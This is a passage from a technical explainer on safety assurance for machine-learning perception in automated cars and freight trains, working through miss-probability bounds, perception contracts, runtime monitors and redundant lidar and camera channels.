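Weighting the two probabilities by the shares of scenes gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 m, or once in 450 frames, and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Dividing by 450 gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

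This bound is a probability per frame. At 40 km/h, it allows one crash every 125 hours, or every 5,000 km. The true rate could be much lower, because many groups of 14 misses are harmless and few junctions have a stopped car waiting. But the bound is too high to support a claim that the car is safe.

Almost 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars there than elsewhere. This is because the crowded sample is small, with only three misses in 67 frames. Ten times as many crowded frames with the same miss rate would cut the bound to less than an eighth of its value without any change to the detector. However, the approximation behind the 11.0% is unreliable with so few misses. An exact calculation gives about 15%, which would make the final bound about 16 times higher.

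### If the misses are not independent

The calculation depends even more on the assumption that misses are independent. If a car missed once is missed in every frame, the probability of 14 misses is the same as that of one miss. In uncrowded scenes, that probability rises from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.067, a factor of nearly 6,000.

Real detectors lie in between. Salay and colleagues accept that independence fails for unusual cars and suggest a separate formula for them. Even a few such cars would dominate the result, as hard objects do for detection delay. If there is one stopped car in 1,000 that the detector always misses, the probability of 14 misses is at least 0.1%, ten times the combined figure in the paper.

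The nine-frame allowance also requires an existing track. Salay and colleagues don't calculate what happens without one, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose the detector misses the stopped car from the moment it comes into view, 34.7 m ahead. The automated car keeps going at 40 km/h and needs 21.6 m to stop, so it has 1.18 s before a crash becomes unavoidable. Twelve misses in a row are enough to use up that time, even if computing and confirmation take no time.

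If a van changes lanes and reveals the stopped car only 25 m ahead, four misses are enough. At a miss rate of 6.7%, four independent misses in a row have a probability of one in 50,000. At 30%, which is plausible for a car just coming into view, the probability is 0.8%. A safety case built on the 14-miss rule therefore needs a separate calculation for new objects.

The worked example also covers only missed detections. It assumes that once the detector finds the car, the reported position, class and speed are correct. A full argument would include other sequences, such as several frames in which the box is in the next lane or the track shows the stopped car driving away. The nine-frame allowance would not help with these, because the tracker still has a track, but a wrong one. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences gives an upper bound on the total probability of failure even if the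 failures are related, as with the divided error allowance in conformal prediction.

### Contracts between perception and control

Different teams usually build the detector and the planner, so each team needs to know what it can expect from the other. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that calculates with such contracts. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, the tool can work out what the detector must guarantee, an operation called the quotient.

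This operation gives the detection rates required for the car at a crosswalk, such as 1.02 − 0.063·d for a pedestrian d cells away. The controller contract holds only for pedestrian detection rates of at least 60%, so the requirement stays at 60% from seven cells onwards, where the formula would give a lower rate. The 30% required for other obstacles is also the lowest rate the contract covers.

If the developer retrains the detector, only its detection rates need checking again. A new controller needs a new contract, from which Pacti can recalculate the detector's requirements. But these contracts contain only detection rates, so they set no limit on how late a detection can be.

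The same kind of contract could include one. Pacti works with linear inequalities, and at a fixed speed the stopping formula is linear. For the running example, at 50 km/h and ten frames a second, it becomes

N + c + 0.72·e ≤ 0.72·d − 12.9

where N is the number of frames from birth to first detection, c the further frames until the tracker confirms the object, e the largest position error in metres and d the distance in metres at which the object appears. With the child at 25 m, the right-hand side is 5.1. If the tracker needs one more frame for confirmation and the position may be wrong by a metre, 3.4 remains, so the detector has to find her within three frames. The teams can agree on a different split without repeating the whole safety analysis.

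### Bounding what perception may report

A perception contract limits individual outputs instead of average rates. For each true state, such as the actual distance to the vehicle ahead, it defines a set of values that the perception software may report. If the true distance is 20 m, for instance, the set might run from 18 to 21 m. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of such a contract:

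- Conformance: the software's output is always in the set, in every lighting and weather condition considered.
- Correctness: the machine stays safe whichever value from the set the controller receives.

Engineers can often prove correctness, because they have equations for the controller and the machine's movement. They can only estimate conformance from samples. With n independent samples and a confidence of 1 − δ, the true share of conforming outputs is at most

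√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

below the measured share. Keeping this margin to one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 samples.

This bound is valid for a contract fixed in advance, but Li and colleagues' algorithm misapplies it by fitting the contract to the same samples used to estimate conformance. A developer should therefore estimate conformance on samples not used for fitting. Even then, at 99% conformance, the proof does not cover one output in 100, and those outputs may be consecutive.

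Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. If the correctness proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions until either the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a case in which the machine is unsafe. It can identify conditions such as a low sun, which a developer could then exclude from the operational design domain.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use such contracts in reverse while the car is driving. Their software estimates which true states could have produced the perception output and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. For example, if the detector reports a car 20 m ahead and the true distance could be from 16 to 22 m, the controller acts as if the car were 16 m ahead.

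A simulation tested this on a car that used a YOLO detector and a lane-finding network to keep its lane and follow another vehicle. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather did. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and trips in these scenarios took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

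In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the safety proof did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller evidently mattered too, since one of the three controllers was involved in nine of the 12 failures and another in none, although all three used the same perception networks in the same weather.

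This correction would help much less with a child the detector has not yet reported. If the detector reports nothing, the road could be empty, or it could have an undetected child on it. Always planning for the second case would mean driving everywhere as if a child might be there, so a planner would have to limit this caution to places where a child could plausibly appear.

### Monitoring the conditions

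Another option is to monitor for conditions that are too difficult for the detector and stop relying on it when they occur. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built such a monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* and applied the ISCaP stopped-car case to it. The monitor uses fuzzy rules, which let an image belong partly to a category. It learned ten groups of conditions from features such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast. The camera detector was unreliable in two of the groups, including certain dark city streets in clear weather, and they excluded both groups from the operational design domain.

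For the remaining conditions, their crash bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about one crash every three minutes. The bound is this high because they count every hazardous miss in a single frame as a crash and leave out the calculation with 14 misses. In effect, they assume that a car missed once is always missed, so the true rate is probably far lower.

The team also compared the monitor with others on images from within the permitted conditions. These are the results for hazardous misses, per 1,000 images:

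| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.2 | 3.5 | 391 |
| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 396 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 5.0 | 32 |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. The other monitors were hardly better than chance. For example, the neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but only by intervening in 77% of all images.

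Salvi and colleagues argue that excluding the difficult conditions left little room for improvement. The test also contained only about a dozen hazardous misses, so it is weak evidence either way. For now, the fuzzy rules look more useful for deciding where a detector may operate than for catching its errors on the road.

### A second detector that works differently

A monitor of this kind checks whether the detector is likely to be wrong, while a second, simpler detector can look for the obstacle directly. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) verified an existing lidar algorithm that doesn't use machine learning and established strict bounds on what it can detect. A developer can use such bounds to work out what kind of lidar is needed to meet a safety standard.

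*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses a similar algorithm in the safety layer of an air taxi, on the grounds that deep learning could not yet be completely verified, as such a layer must be. The algorithm measures the slope of the line between points hit by neighbouring lidar beams. This line is nearly level on flat ground and steep on an upright object, so the algorithm reports an obstacle when the line's angle exceeds a threshold.

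Whether enough beams hit an object depends mostly on geometry. If the beams are 0.4° apart vertically, about six hit a child 1.1 m tall at 25 m, but only about two at 80 m. The colour of her coat affects detection much less than it would with a camera, and no one has to train the algorithm to recognise children. The algorithm can therefore support timely detection and show where the near side of an obstacle is. It does not classify the obstacle, and it needs a tracker to estimate velocity. It could also miss objects that lie flat on the road or return too little light.

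*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which SMIRK's safety case follows, allows lighter requirements for a learned component if a component without machine learning provides redundancy. How much lighter they can be depends on how often both components fail on the same object. If a camera detector misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar algorithm misses 2%, both miss the same 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 2% if the camera detector also misses everyone the lidar algorithm misses.

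### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues show how far redundancy can reduce a calculated failure rate. They analyse obstacle detection for unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and its tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Each detection module has two cameras. One feeds a neural network and the other conventional image-processing software. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.04², or 0.16%. With two obstacles a day, or periods of degraded images, a single module would fail dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

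The full system has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. Its calculated failure rate is

(2/24)·0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is about 300 times better than required. Two modules would reach only 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The drawback is that a false alarm from any of the six channels can stop the train.

The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ holds only if all six channels fail independently. Suppose all six miss one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object against a dark track at night. The failure rate is then at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. The system can meet the target only if all six channels miss the same obstacle no more than once in about 830,000 obstacles.

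Gleirscher and colleagues recognise this problem. Their design uses separate cameras, processors and power supplies. If fog or snow blinds the cameras, the system is meant to detect the degraded images and stop the train. They propose checking whether the two kinds of software are independent by finding the pixels each one bases its decision on and applying a statistical test to the results. If the test shows a dependence, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure.

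This evidence is useful but indirect. Two programs can rely on different pixels and still miss the same dark object. A test can also fail to detect dependence that exists, especially at rates as low as one in 830,000. A more direct test would run all six channels on the same obstacles and count the ones that every channel misses. But to show with 95% confidence that the shared miss rate is low enough, a developer would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss.

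The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against design errors or imperfect learning. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to UL 4600, which allows a safety case to include a trained network's remaining errors. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) recommend limiting machine learning to perception, so that engineers can certify the rest of the train's control system under the existing railway standards. They consider this feasible for freight and metro trains but not for high-speed passenger trains, because obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

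Redundancy works best when the channels have different weaknesses. A camera that performs poorly in low contrast and a lidar that performs poorly on flat objects can compensate for each other, but two networks trained on the same images may miss the same objects. Channels that pass their results to the same tracker also share its errors, so an overly strict confirmation rule delays detections from all of them. Adding sensors to the car's roof does not help detect a child who is still completely hidden behind a parked van.
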